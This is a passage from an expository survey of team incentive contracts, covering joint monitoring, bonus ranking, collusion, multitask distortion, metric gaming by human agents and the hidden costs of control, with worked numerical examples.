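With no fine, each of the three gets nothing when output is below 3. Larger fines bring the surplus closer to 2, and Legros and Matthews found that the only limit is how much the partners can afford to lose. If everyone follows the plan, output never falls below 3 and nobody pays a fine.

The threat must still be credible, and a fine of 36.8 is large for people who normally earn about 1 each. The rule is also vulnerable to collusion. If the fourth partner and one colleague secretly agreed to shirk on the same day, he would collect about 110 in fines, enough to reimburse his accomplice and leave both far better off at the others' expense. Bad luck could also trigger the fines when nobody is at fault. The fourth partner also has no reason to shirk exactly as often as the plan requires, since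 he gains the same whatever he does. Legros suggests that a randomising device could tell each partner privately what to do, or that the shirking could exist only in the partners' beliefs about one another.

### Partners who can see one another

People who work side by side often have some idea of what their neighbours are doing. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, proved that in a partnership of at least three people, if one partner can see what another does, a balanced rule can achieve the first-best exactly, with negligible fines or none.

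If the four partners use his rule, the observer gives a good or bad report on the observed partner before anyone knows the output. The table shows the payments for one version.

| Report and output | Observer | Observed partner | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, output 4 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Good, output 3 | 0.03 | 2.97 | 0 |
| Bad, output 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.48 |
| Bad, output 4 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.48 |

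If the observed partner slacks off, the observer expects output to fall short and so earns slightly more by giving a bad report. That report would leave the observed partner with nothing, so he works. Because he is sure to work, he can collect the penalties from the other two partners. If output falls short after a good report, they get nothing and he receives almost everything. The observer works because he gets almost nothing when output falls short.

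Penalizing one partner based on the other's report does not work when there are only two, because any penalty would have to go to the observer, who could then slack off and blame the observed partner.

The observer has only a weak incentive to be honest. When output is 4, he gets 1.04 whichever report he gives, while a bad report would bring the other two partners an extra 0.48 each. They could bribe him to lie about someone who worked. Miller acknowledges that his rules allow this if the partners can make side payments. He also assumes that output does not depend on luck and that the observer sees his colleague's effort perfectly.

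### When luck or risk aversion helps

Random variation in output sometimes makes it easier to tell who shirked. Suppose two risk-neutral partners run a project that can fail, do moderately well or succeed. If both work, the chances of these results are 10, 10 and 80 per cent. If either partner shirks, the chance of success falls to 40 per cent. The chance of failure rises to 50 per cent if the first partner shirks, and the chance of a moderate result rises to 50 per cent if the second does.

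The partners can agree that the first pays the second 25 after a failure, and the second pays the first 25 after a moderate result. Shirking then costs either partner an extra 0.4 × 25 = 10 on average, enough to deter him if effort costs 10. The payments cancel out on average if both work, and no money leaves the partnership. Legros and Matsushima (1991) showed exactly when a partnership with uncertain output can reach the first-best. They also showed that when partners' losses are limited, only the average limit matters, so a rich partner can make up for a poor one.

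Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that risk aversion, which usually makes incentives more expensive, can help a group that divides its whole output. The members share equally if output reaches the first-best level, and otherwise a lottery decides how it is divided. Under a "scapegoat" contract, one randomly chosen member is penalized and the others share the output. Under a "massacre" contract, one randomly chosen member takes everything and all the others are penalized.

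For a risk-neutral partner, these lotteries are worth as much on average as an equal share, so they do nothing to deter shirking. Suppose instead that the four partners are risk-averse, and each gets utility 1 − exp(1 − w) from pay of w. The first-best effort is still 1, and if all four partners make it, each has a utility of −0.5 net of the cost of his effort. If nobody can lose more than his pay, a partner can get as much as −0.40 by shirking under the scapegoat contract, so he shirks. Under the massacre contract he can get at most −1.07 by shirking, so he works. The scapegoat contract would also deter him if the loser had to pay the others about 0.19 out of his own money.

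Rasmusen proved that if any balanced contract can achieve the first-best with identical risk-averse partners, the massacre contract can, because no other lottery exposes a shirker to as much risk. But after a shortfall and before the draw, everyone would prefer to cancel the lottery and share the output equally, just as they would prefer sharing it to throwing it away. He suggests drawing lots after the work is done but before anyone knows the output. A member who has worked, and believes the others have too, expects the lottery never to apply and has no reason to object to the draw, so anyone who objects must have shirked. After the draw, the winner will block any change.

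This reasoning fails when output depends on luck, because partners who have all worked would then sometimes face the lottery. The more they fear it, the more compensation they would need to join the partnership.

### Fairness within the group

Another way to pay a group is to give each worker a share of the value of a successful project and let the principal keep the rest. The principal then has no reason to want the project to fail, but the smallest shares that get everyone to work can seem unfair. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example in which a project is worth 1 if it succeeds. One worker raises the chance of success by 0.5 and another raises it by 0.25, each at a cost of 0.05. The first will work for a share of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, while the second needs 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so the worker who contributes more gets half as much.

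Chen and colleagues call a contract fair if no worker would gain by swapping shares with another, taking into account that the swap might change who works. If these two swapped, the second worker would stop working. The first would earn 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05 net of effort, compared with 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.025 before, so the original contract is unfair to him. Raising his share to 0.133 is just enough that he no longer gains from the swap, and it lowers the principal's expected profit from 0.525 to 0.5.

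They proved that this pattern holds whenever each worker adds no more to a larger team than to a smaller one. The best fair contract then sets a minimum share for everyone and pays more only to workers who would otherwise shirk. Paying everyone the same share is also fair but can be more expensive. In the example, equal pay leaves the principal 0.45, whether she hires both workers at 0.2 or only the first at 0.1. The best fair contract earns her at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract.

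This definition of fairness rules out envy but does not reward contribution. In the example, the second worker adds half as much to the chance of success as the first but gets the larger share.

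## Preventing workers from shirking together

A group paid for reaching an all-or-nothing target can settle on doing nothing, and workers paid for agreeing with one another can settle on an answer that takes no effort. In both cases everyone working is also an equilibrium, but the scheme doesn't ensure that workers reach it. A principal who wants to be sure that everyone works needs unique implementation, which means designing pay so that everyone working is the only equilibrium.

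### Why equal bonuses may not be enough

Two workers, Adam and Ben, each decide whether to work on a joint project, and working costs 10. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 if neither works, 0.4 if one does and 0.9 if both do. The principal sees only whether it succeeded, and pay cannot fall below zero.

If Adam expects Ben to work, his own effort raises the chance of success by 0.5, so a bonus of 20 for success is just enough to compensate him for that effort. The same is true of Ben. When both work, the chance of success is 0.9, so the principal expects to pay 0.9 × 40 = 36. The table shows Adam's gain after subtracting effort.

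| | Ben works | Ben shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Adam works | 8 | −2 |
| Adam shirks | 8 | 4 |

If Adam expects Ben to shirk, his own effort adds only 0.2 to the chance of success, which is worth 4 to him. He therefore shirks, and Ben shirks for the same reason. Each then gains 4 instead of 8, but neither can do better by changing only his own effort.

With a bonus of 20, even a slight doubt that his colleague will work is enough to make a worker shirk. If he thinks his colleague will work with probability q, he needs a bonus of 10/(0.2 + 0.3q), which is 20.6 when q is 95 per cent. With equal bonuses of 25, each man works if he thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to, and the principal expects to pay 45. With 28.6 each, even odds are enough, and she expects to pay 51.4. Each man will work whatever he expects of the other only if the bonuses are at least 50 each, which raises her expected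 payment to at least 90.

The workers could try to reassure each other. According to *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2024), a set of lectures on Winter's 2004 article of the same title, the lower, equal bonuses are enough if workers can coordinate as a group. But a promise to work isn't very convincing here, because Adam would make it even if he planned to shirk. He would then gain 8 if Ben works and only 4 if Ben doesn't. Experience with a colleague is probably better evidence. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux 2024), a survey of the theory, cites MacLeod's argument that group bonuses are less effective where workers change jobs often, because they have less time to learn what to expect of one another.

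### Ranking identical workers

Winter's solution is to make one worker's effort certain and let the other rely on it. The principal offers Adam a bonus of 50, enough to make him work even if Ben shirks. Ben can infer that Adam will work, so a bonus of 20 is enough for him. Each bonus needs an extra penny to break ties. Joint shirking is no longer an equilibrium, and total expected pay rises from 36 to 0.9 × 70 = 63. After subtracting effort, Adam gains 35 on average and Ben gains 8, although they do the same work equally well.

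With more workers, the principal ranks them and offers each a bonus just large enough to make him work if everyone above him works and everyone below him shirks. Winter gives an example with three tasks that must all succeed, where a shirker's task succeeds half the time. The workers' effort costs are nearly equal, at 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, but the best bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2.

The firm pays least in bonuses when it ranks the worker with the lowest effort cost first. If effort costs Adam 10 and Ben 12, ranking Adam first requires bonuses of 50 and 24, a total of 74, while ranking Ben first requires 60 and 20, a total of 80. A tiny difference in ability can therefore decide who gets the large bonus. Winter offers this as a reason why managers of the same firm get very different bonuses even when none of them has authority over the others, though differences in bargaining power could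 produce the same pattern.

Winter proved that the best scheme pays every worker differently if and only if each additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. Suppose instead that the chance of success were 0.2 if neither Adam nor Ben worked, 0.7 if one did and 0.9 if both did. Adam would add 0.2 if Ben worked and 0.5 if he didn't, so a bonus large enough to make Adam work in the first case would also be large enough in the second. The same is true for Ben, so they could be paid equal bonuses.

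The problem also disappears if Ben can see, before he starts, whether Adam worked. With a bonus of 20, Ben works if Adam did and shirks if he didn't. If Adam shirked, the chance of success would fall from 0.9 to 0.2, so a bonus of 10/0.7 = 14.3 is enough to make him work. Expected pay falls to 30.9, and the worker who goes last now gets the larger bonus.

### Keeping the ranking secret

When the workers act at the same time, the principal can save money by not telling them who ranks first. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) found that private contracts cost less than Winter's public ones and lead to equal pay for identical workers. Under the bonus formula, a worker needs a bonus of 50 if he is sure that his colleague will shirk and 20 if he is sure that his colleague will work, an average of 35. A worker who thinks the two are equally likely needs only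 28.6, so the principal pays less when both workers are unsure than when one is sure that his colleague will work and the other is sure that his colleague will shirk.

The principal has to give the workers a reason for this 50% confidence. In one version of the paper's construction, she secretly draws a number from 1 to 100, then tosses a coin to decide which worker gets that number and which gets the next one up. Number 1 carries a bonus of 50, number 101 carries 20, and every other number carries 28.6.

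A worker with number 1 works whatever his colleague does. A worker with number 2 knows that his colleague is equally likely to have 1 or 3, and that number 1 works, so a bonus of 28.6 is enough to make him work even if number 3 shirks. Number 3 then knows that number 2 works, so the same bonus is enough for him, and the same reasoning applies up to number 101. Both workers are nearly always offered 28.6, and their expected total pay is 51.5. By drawing from a longer list, the employer can bring this as close as she likes to 51.4, the expected cost of equal public bonuses of 28.6. Those public bonuses motivate both workers only if each already thinks the other is at least 50% likely to work.

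If the workers' effort costs differ, secrecy still helps as long as the gap is not too wide. In this example, it helps unless one worker's effort costs more than 6.25 times the other's.

Under this scheme, a worker with number 60 has to follow 59 steps of reasoning and believe that his colleague does too. The scheme also fails if the workers compare letters. If both see 28.6, joint shirking is an equilibrium again, because working alone would bring in only 5.7 for an effort that costs 10. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can prove their terms to one another, the principal may do no better than with public contracts. They suggest that this is why many firms forbid staff to discuss pay. But firms may also want workers not to know one another's pay when they negotiate, so the bans are weak evidence for the theory.

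### Choosing whom to evaluate together

The principal can also reduce the uncertainty by collecting more detailed results. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021) consider a principal who can collect only a limited number of results, each showing whether everyone in a particular group completed their task. The table applies their formula to four workers doing the pass–fail job used throughout, where effort costs 10 and the probability of passing is 0.9 for a worker who works and 0.5 for one who shirks.

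| Groups | Expected pay if working need only be one equilibrium | Expected pay if it must be the only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Four individuals | 90 | 90 |
| Two pairs | 90 | 126 |
| A group of three and one individual | 90 | 158 |
| One group of four | 90 | 267 |

Finer results can be worth a great deal to the principal, but only if she doesn't trust the workers to choose the good equilibrium. In the group of four, the top-ranked worker must be willing to work even if the other three shirk, which takes a bonus of 10/(0.4 × 0.5³) = 200. Each additional member doubles that bonus, so equal groups are best.

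When effort costs differ, the principal should mix low-cost and high-cost workers in each group. Suppose effort costs two of the four workers 10 each and the other two 20 each. Two mixed pairs cost the principal 171, while pairing like with like costs her 189, because a high-cost worker then has to take the expensive top rank. When one person does several tasks, she should instead pair easy tasks with each other. If the production process determines which workers can be grouped together, she should generally put high-cost workers in smaller groups.

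Halac and colleagues point to a large Indian garment maker that, according to another study, matched high-ability managers with low-ability workers and vice versa. Managers there said they wanted every team to meet a minimum standard, which fits the theory only loosely.

Even separate results don't stop workers from shirking together if the principal rescues failures. In an example adapted from Glover's *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (2012), two divisions do unrelated pass–fail jobs, and headquarters turns both results into passes whenever both are about to fail. A bonus of 27.8 per pass is then just enough for each manager to work if the other does. If both shirk, headquarters rescues them a quarter of the time, and each gains 20.8, compared with 15.3 if both work. Glover shows that the best contract pays a manager only when he passes and the other fails, so nobody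 is paid after a rescue.

### Letting workers check one another

Workers who do related tasks can often judge one another better than the principal can, but paying them based on one another's reports can bring back joint shirking. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) found in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* that the cheapest scheme without this risk is a chain. The principal checks the worker whose task is closest to her own expertise, then uses that worker's findings to check the next one, and so on.

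Suppose Adam and Ben each investigate a yes-or-no question at a cost of 10, and the principal knows the answer to a related question. If both men work, Adam's answer matches hers 90 per cent of the time. Ben's answer matches Adam's 90 per cent of the time but hers only 82 per cent, because his question is less closely related to hers. A guess matches half the time. Paying Adam 25 for matching the principal and Ben 25 for matching Adam costs 45 on average. Comparing both men directly with the principal would cost 48.1.

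In the chain, Adam's pay doesn't depend on Ben, so Adam works whatever he expects of Ben, and Ben can rely on that. If the principal also used Ben's answer to check Adam, paying Adam 25 only when all three answers agreed, her total cost would fall to 42.75, but both men could then say "yes" to everything. Adam would gain 12.5 on average instead of 10.25, Ben would gain 25 instead of 12.5, and neither would want to start working.

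Linking two workers' rewards costs more when their tasks are less related, so the principal has a reason to keep the project close to what she already knows. Ichihashi and colleagues suggest assigning tasks randomly and privately. Workers usually get different tasks, but occasionally two get nearly the same one, with a large bonus if their results agree. Workers cannot tell when this has happened, so the possibility motivates all of them.

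### A reward that nobody collects

In *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, Park and Song (2025) remove joint shirking at almost no extra cost by offering workers a bonus for reporting a colleague who shirks. The principal pays the bonus only if the report comes with proof and the project succeeds.

In the joint project, suppose that checking on a colleague costs 1 and, if he is shirking, produces proof half the time. The principal offers each man 21 if the project succeeds, plus 70 if he has also proved that the other shirked. If Adam is fairly sure that Ben will work, the 21 is enough to make him work too. If he has doubts, the chance of earning the 70 makes it worth checking on Ben, and also worth working, because the 70 is paid only if the project succeeds. Adam therefore works whatever he expects Ben to do. Ben is in the same position, so both work, neither checks, and the principal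 never pays for a report. Her expected cost is 37.8, which falls to 36.2 with a success bonus of 20.10 and a reporting bonus of 610.

The reward for reporting a colleague must depend on the project's success. Otherwise, a worker who expected his colleague to shirk would shirk as well and report him.

An employer can also prevent joint shirking by getting workers to reveal their own shirking. Glover describes two division managers whose effort costs 1 each and who earn 10 for succeeding when the other fails. It is an equilibrium for both to work, but also for both to shirk, which they prefer. Doubling the bonus would remove the shirking equilibrium but double the cost. Instead, headquarters can ask each manager to forecast his own division's result and pay a tiny reward for being right. With suitable rewards, a manager who has shirked does best to forecast failure, and that forecast doubles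 his colleague's bonus. A manager who expects the other to shirk therefore expects the larger bonus and works, and headquarters ends up paying hardly more than before.

### Side payments and agreed reports

These schemes assume that workers can't make binding deals with one another. With the reporting bonus of 70, Ben could agree to shirk while Adam works and reports him. Together they would gain 19.8, compared with 17.8 if both worked, so Adam could compensate Ben. With the bonus of 610, they would gain far more.

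Relative pay is especially vulnerable to collusion. The prize of 50 described earlier, for whichever of two workers does better at the pass–fail job, is just large enough to make working worthwhile. If the winner has agreed to give the loser even 1, the gap between winning and losing shrinks to 48, and neither works. This can happen even if they can't see each other's effort, and a larger prize doesn't help if they split it equally.

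Suppose the principal instead pays a bonus only to a worker who passes while his colleague fails. One of them collects it 18 per cent of the time if both work and 50 per cent of the time if both shirk, so no bonus of any size would make the pair prefer working. On a harder job, where a worker passes with probability 0.5 if he works and 0.2 if he shirks, a large enough bonus can deter them. It must be at least 66.7 to deter each worker from shirking alone, and at least 111 to deter them from shirking together as well.

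Fleckinger and colleagues explain that when workers can't observe one another's effort, the principal never gains from their side deals, because she could have written the same payments into her own contract. Risk-averse workers will want to insure each other against bad luck, which makes incentives more expensive.

When workers can see one another's effort, the principal can in theory get this information from them at no extra cost, as Ching-To Ma showed in 1988. In a version of the pass–fail job, each worker reports on the other before the results are in, and is paid only if his colleague reports that he worked. He then gets 11.1 if he reported that the colleague worked and the colleague passes, or 20 if he reported that the colleague shirked and the colleague fails. Each does best to tell the truth if the other does, and average pay is 10, the first-best cost. But if both agree to shirk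 and report that the other worked, each gains 5.6 instead of nothing. Fleckinger and colleagues cite a suggestion that firms are reluctant to base pay on peer evaluations because they fear such deals.

Collusion can help the principal if the workers see one another's effort and can enforce an agreement about it. They then act like one person with two tasks, so she can pay them as one. As with pooled tasks, a joint prize of 35.7 for two passes is enough, and it costs her 14.5 per worker instead of 22.5. Each worker's half of the prize is too small to make him work without an agreement, but the pair gains by agreeing that both will work.

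### When colleagues stay together

Few workers sign contracts with each other about effort, but people who work together for a long time can enforce an informal agreement by threatening to stop cooperating. Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, showed that such threats can make group bonuses the best scheme.

Suppose two workers who can see each other's effort do the pass–fail job month after month, and the principal pays each a bonus only when both pass. If one shirks, the other shirks from then on. A worker who shirks therefore gains this month but loses in every later month. If he values next month at a fraction δ of this month, the bonus has to be at least 10/(0.36 + 0.2δ) to keep him working.

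| Value of next month relative to this one (δ) | Bonus for each worker when both pass | Expected pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 21.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.9 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Close to 1 | 17.9 | 14.5 |

When pay depends on joint performance, motivating patient colleagues costs the principal almost as little as motivating a pair with a binding agreement. Each worker can credibly threaten to stop working if the other shirks, because neither has a reason to work alone. Under relative pay, the workers' patience hurts the principal, because they prefer to shirk together and can sustain this by threatening to compete again if either one breaks the arrangement.

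Even two periods can be enough. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover, 1997) studies a team that repeats a task when the principal can see only group performance. Applied to Adam and Ben's project, its result implies that the principal should offer 20 each in the last period, as before, but only 10/0.7 = 14.3 each in the first. Adam could gain 2.9 by shirking in the first period while Ben works. But Ben can respond by shirking in the last period, when joint shirking is also an equilibrium, and this would cost Adam 4. Total expected pay over the two periods is 61.7 instead of 72. Removing the joint-shirking equilibrium cost the principal 27, but here she should leave it in place because it lets her pay less in the first period.

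The punishment hurts Ben as much as Adam, and Glover concedes that people who choose the better equilibrium while all goes well might be expected to choose it after a lapse too. But he thinks real people may become less accommodating once someone has broken an understanding. The principal is also relying on the two not to start shirking together unprovoked.

Glover warns of a different danger when one worker's effort can largely replace another's. Colleagues who stay on the same team indefinitely may then take turns working, and only strong incentives prevent this.

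Shared luck also limits the use of group bonuses, because the principal pays them whenever good luck makes everyone succeed. Glover calculates when relative pay becomes cheaper over two periods if the principal can see each worker's result. With the pass–fail probabilities, relative pay is cheaper when shared luck makes both workers pass regardless of effort more than about 15 per cent of the time.

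## Keeping pay from distorting unmeasured work

The schemes described so far reward work that leaves some record, but most jobs also include work that leaves none. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, he can raise them by drilling pupils for the test, which leaves less time for discussion, writing and whatever else the test omits. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave this problem its standard model. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave pupils in her geography classes the answers to a state test.

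### When the best bonus is zero

In the model, the agent divides his effort among several tasks, and effort on one can make effort on the others more burdensome. He will willingly do some work for a fixed wage, and the principal needs a bonus only to get more. The agent is risk-averse, his results depend partly on luck, and any bonus pays a constant rate per unit of measured result.

Suppose the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2. An extra hour is worth B₁ to her on task 1 and B₂ on task 2. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more costly to the agent as he does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much an hour on one task adds to the cost of an extra hour on the other. The best bonus rate for task 1 is

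α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where r and σ² have the same meaning as in the earlier formula for the best commission rate. If the tasks do not interact, C₁₂ is zero and the result is that earlier rate multiplied by B₁. If they compete, each extra hour that a bonus draws to task 1 takes C₁₂/C₂₂ hours from task 2, and the principal has to subtract the value of that lost time.

In this illustration, a teacher on a fixed wage spends 10 hours a week on test preparation and 10 on discussion. The marginal cost of each task rises by 1 with each extra hour spent on it, and C₁₂ is 0.5, so every two extra hours of preparation take one hour from discussion. An hour of preparation is worth 10 to the school and an hour of discussion is worth 20. If the school pays a bonus of 3 for each hour of preparation reflected in test results, the teacher moves to 14 hours of preparation and 8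 of discussion. The school gains 40 from the extra preparation and loses 40 from the reduced discussion, and the teacher's extra effort costs him 6, which the school has to make up in pay. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the test measures preparation perfectly.

The table shows how the best bonus changes with the value of the unmeasured work. The noisy test has an rσ² of 1.

| Value of an hour of discussion | Best bonus, perfect test | Best bonus, noisy test |
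|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | −5 | −2.9 |

In the last row, the school would like to pay less for higher scores, but a teacher can easily lower scores on purpose, so the best feasible bonus is zero. If discussion made test preparation easier instead of harder, with a C₁₂ of −0.5, the perfect-test bonus in the second row would rise from 5 to 15.

A bonus does the most damage when the agent cares only about his total hours and not about how he divides them. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task then draws all his time to it. Holmström and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in this case is a fixed wage, even for a risk-neutral agent. On a fixed wage he does not mind how he divides his time, so the principal can tell him how to divide it.

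Holmström and Milgrom offer an explanation for why home remodelling contracts rarely penalise late completion, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder racing to meet a deadline may skimp on details that the homeowner cannot specify in a contract. Commercial construction contracts often include such penalties, and commercial buyers are better at specifying and checking quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would void a deadline.

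This kind of distortion looks like an improvement in the records, because the principal has only the figures that rise. To detect it, she needs an occasional measure that doesn't affect pay, such as a different test for a sample of pupils. If scores rise on the test that affects pay but not on the other one, the teachers have probably been teaching to the test.

### Redesigning the job

The school could split the job instead of weakening the bonus. If one teacher did all the test preparation and another led all the discussion, it could pay the first a strong bonus and the second a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom studied how to divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They found that the workers should not share any task, because a bonus for a task makes pay depend partly on luck, and sharing the task would expose both workers to that risk. If one worker is to put in more effort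 than the other, that worker should do the tasks that are easiest to measure and have stronger incentives. Jobs often can't be split this way. For example, a machinist who works faster on a part can't leave the care to a colleague.

The principal can also make unmeasured work more attractive by removing whatever competes with it. Suppose an hour of the main job is worth 10 to a firm, and t hours of personal business are worth 16t − 2t² to the worker. A clerk on a fixed wage does personal business until more of it would bring him nothing, which happens at 4 hours. It is worth 32 to him and costs the firm 40, so the firm should ban it. A salesperson who earns a commission of 8 per hour of work stops at 2 hours, because any more would be worth less to him than the commission. His personal business is worth 24 to him and costs the firm 20, so the firm should allow it.

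Holmström and Milgrom assume that a complete ban on an activity, such as personal phone calls, is easier to enforce than a limit. Their model predicts rigid rules where performance is hard to measure, which is how they explain bureaucracy. It also predicts more reliance on performance pay for people who work from home.

Ownership can also solve the problem. When they wrote, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. In the model, strong incentives to sell do not lead a franchisee to run the business down, because he owns it and loses money if he neglects it. A salaried manager given the same sales incentives would not have that reason to look after it.

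Anderson and Schmittlein studied electronics firms that could employ salespeople or use independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure individual sales. Holmström and Milgrom see two reasons for this. An employer owns the customer goodwill its salespeople build, and it can more easily stop them from selling other firms' products.

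### Cutoffs, categories and rivals

Agents often know things about the work that the principal doesn't, and can use this knowledge to exploit a scheme's rules. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) call this gaming. Besides shifting effort to measured tasks, an agent can change how results are classified or when they occur.

Some law schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median admission score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment rate, in order to improve their positions in the *U.S. News* rankings, which used a published formula. In the United States, public report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid very sick patients. Such behavior appears in the records as improving results alongside a changing mix of cases, with fewer severely ill patients or more students in a category that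 the formula leaves out.

Timing matters most when pay jumps at a cutoff, as under the pass/fail contracts described earlier. Suppose a salesperson normally sells 100 units a month and gets a bonus of 500 for selling 105. He can persuade five April customers to buy in March by giving each a discount of 50. The firm pays the bonus, loses 250 in discounts and sells no more over the two months. Ian Larkin (2014) estimated that this sort of discounting cost a software vendor 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. Another study that Ederer and colleagues cite found that some airlines concentrated on flights about to arrive 15 minutes late, the point at which a public ranking counted them as late.

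The sales records show 105 for March and 95 for April. Across the sales force, results cluster just above the cutoff and few fall just below it. Extra effort would raise the two-month total, while shifting sales between months leaves it the same. The constant commission described earlier would give a salesperson no reason to shift sales.

Pay based on rank gives workers a reason to sabotage one another. In the earlier example, a prize of 50 goes to whichever of two workers does better at the pass–fail job, with a coin toss for ties. Suppose one worker can lower his colleague's chance of a pass from 0.9 to 0.5, for example by withholding information. His own chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 10 to him, the same as his own effort. If both workers sabotage each other, each still wins half the time and the principal pays the same 50, but she gets an average of 1 pass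 instead of 1.8.

Holmström and Milgrom cite Edward Lazear's argument that pay gaps should be smaller where cooperation matters. In this example, though, neither man would work for a smaller prize. A larger group helps more, because when ten workers divide a pool of 225 among those who pass, harming one colleague in this way is worth only about 1.1. The principal could also rank workers who have no access to one another's work. Sabotage is hard to distinguish from shirking in the records, but the failures it causes should cluster where one worker depends on another, such as at the handover between shifts.

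### Keeping the weights secret

Agents can't easily exploit rules they don't know. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service examiners should not reveal which parts of the syllabus they would test, so that candidates would have to study all of it. After English hospitals gamed a published list of performance indicators, Bevan and Hood (2004) recommended making hospital assessments more random.

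Ederer and colleagues modelled this defence for a principal who wants balanced effort on two tasks. Some agents find the first task easier, others the second, and only the agent knows which kind he is. They proved that if she openly announces linear pay, she cannot get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, even by letting each choose from a menu of contracts.

Suppose each worker has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, and an hour on the task he prefers is less tiring by an amount worth 1 to him. If the principal pays 10 for an hour's worth of results on either task, each worker does only the task he prefers. If she raises the rate for the second task to 12, everyone does only the second task.

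Now suppose she announces that she will toss a coin to choose one of the two tasks, then pay 20 for each hour's worth of results on that task and nothing for the other. A worker who does only one task will get either 200 or nothing. A worker who would give up about 43 to avoid a fair bet of 100 spends 5.25 hours on the task he prefers and 4.75 on the other, and gets either 105 or 95. A worker who would give up only 5 to avoid the same bet splits his time 7.5 to 2.5. A risk-neutral worker does only the task he prefers.

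The coin toss itself adds little risk for a cautious worker, since he has nearly evened out the two payments. Luck in the results adds more, because his pay no longer averages it over two tasks. If each result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 hours' worth, he needs about 8 as compensation for the risk, compared with 4 under the open scheme.

Ederer and colleagues proved that some open contract is better than any secret one if the principal knows the agent's preferences, if the agent is not cautious enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal does not value balance enough. A secret contract is better than every open one if agents only slightly prefer one task to the other, if they are very risk-averse and the measurements are precise, or if luck affects both results in almost the same way. These results apply only to contracts that are linear once any randomness in their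 terms is resolved. To notice the problem, the principal also needs to look at each worker's results, because if equal numbers of workers prefer each task, the averages look balanced even when each worker is neglecting one of them.

In a 2014 version of the article, Ederer and colleagues also let the principal choose the weights after seeing the results. She then bases pay on whichever task costs her less, so a worker who favours one task gets paid for the other. If luck did not affect results in the example above, he would split his hours exactly evenly. This scheme also exposes him to less risk than the coin toss.

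### A contractor who hides his tools

A contractor may hide which tool he uses as well as how much effort he makes. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, consider a contractor who answers questions with a language model. He secretly chooses between a cheap model and a better one, and decides how many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) to spend on each answer. More tokens raise accuracy by smaller and smaller amounts, up to a ceiling that depends on the model. The principal sees only the accuracy and pays him a share of its value. Sreenivas and Larson fitted accuracy curves to two small models answering mathematics problems, with ceilings of 50 and 82 per cent, and assumed that the better model cost four times as much per token. With these figures, the contractor uses the cheap model until his share reaches 37 per cent. If the principal could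 insist on the better model, the best share would be about 23 per cent, so his hidden choice costs her another 14 per cent of the value. Paying the higher share is still worthwhile, because accuracy is then about 70 per cent, compared with 43 per cent under the best contract for the cheap model. In the records, a contractor who uses the cheap model keeps failing the harder questions however many tokens he spends. Paying him per token would make things worse, since he would gain by padding his answers. The main analysis assumes that the principal can check accuracy for free.

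### When control and pay reduce willing effort

A fixed wage solves these problems well only if the agent willingly does some unmeasured work, and control may weaken that willingness. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether it does in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), using a game in which an agent has 120 points and decides how many to give up for the principal, who receives two points for each one. Before the agent chooses, the principal can leave him free or force him to give at least a small minimum. Each agent stated what he would do in both cases. If agents were purely selfish, they would give nothing when free and the minimum when forced, so control would always help the principal. The table shows the average number of points that agents gave up.

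| Minimum | If the principal leaves the agent free | If she imposes the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The two lower minimums left the principal worse off because agents who would have given more cut back. The highest minimum helped her because it forced selfish agents to give enough to offset those cuts. Falk and Kosfeld concluded that agents see control as a sign of distrust.

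Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment four times with the two lower minimums. They also found that some agents gave less when controlled, but this loss was usually smaller than the gain from selfish agents. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this outcome as mixed. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran a version in which choices did not affect anyone's earnings, the losses did outweigh the gains. People may therefore say they would resent control more than they actually do when money is at stake.

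Later experiments tested what the effect depends on. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2017), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, compared control by the principal with control by a third party. Agents put in more effort when the principal had chosen not to control them than when the third party had, so part of the apparent penalty for control is a reward for trust. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports that this penalty is smaller when restrictions come from impersonal rules.

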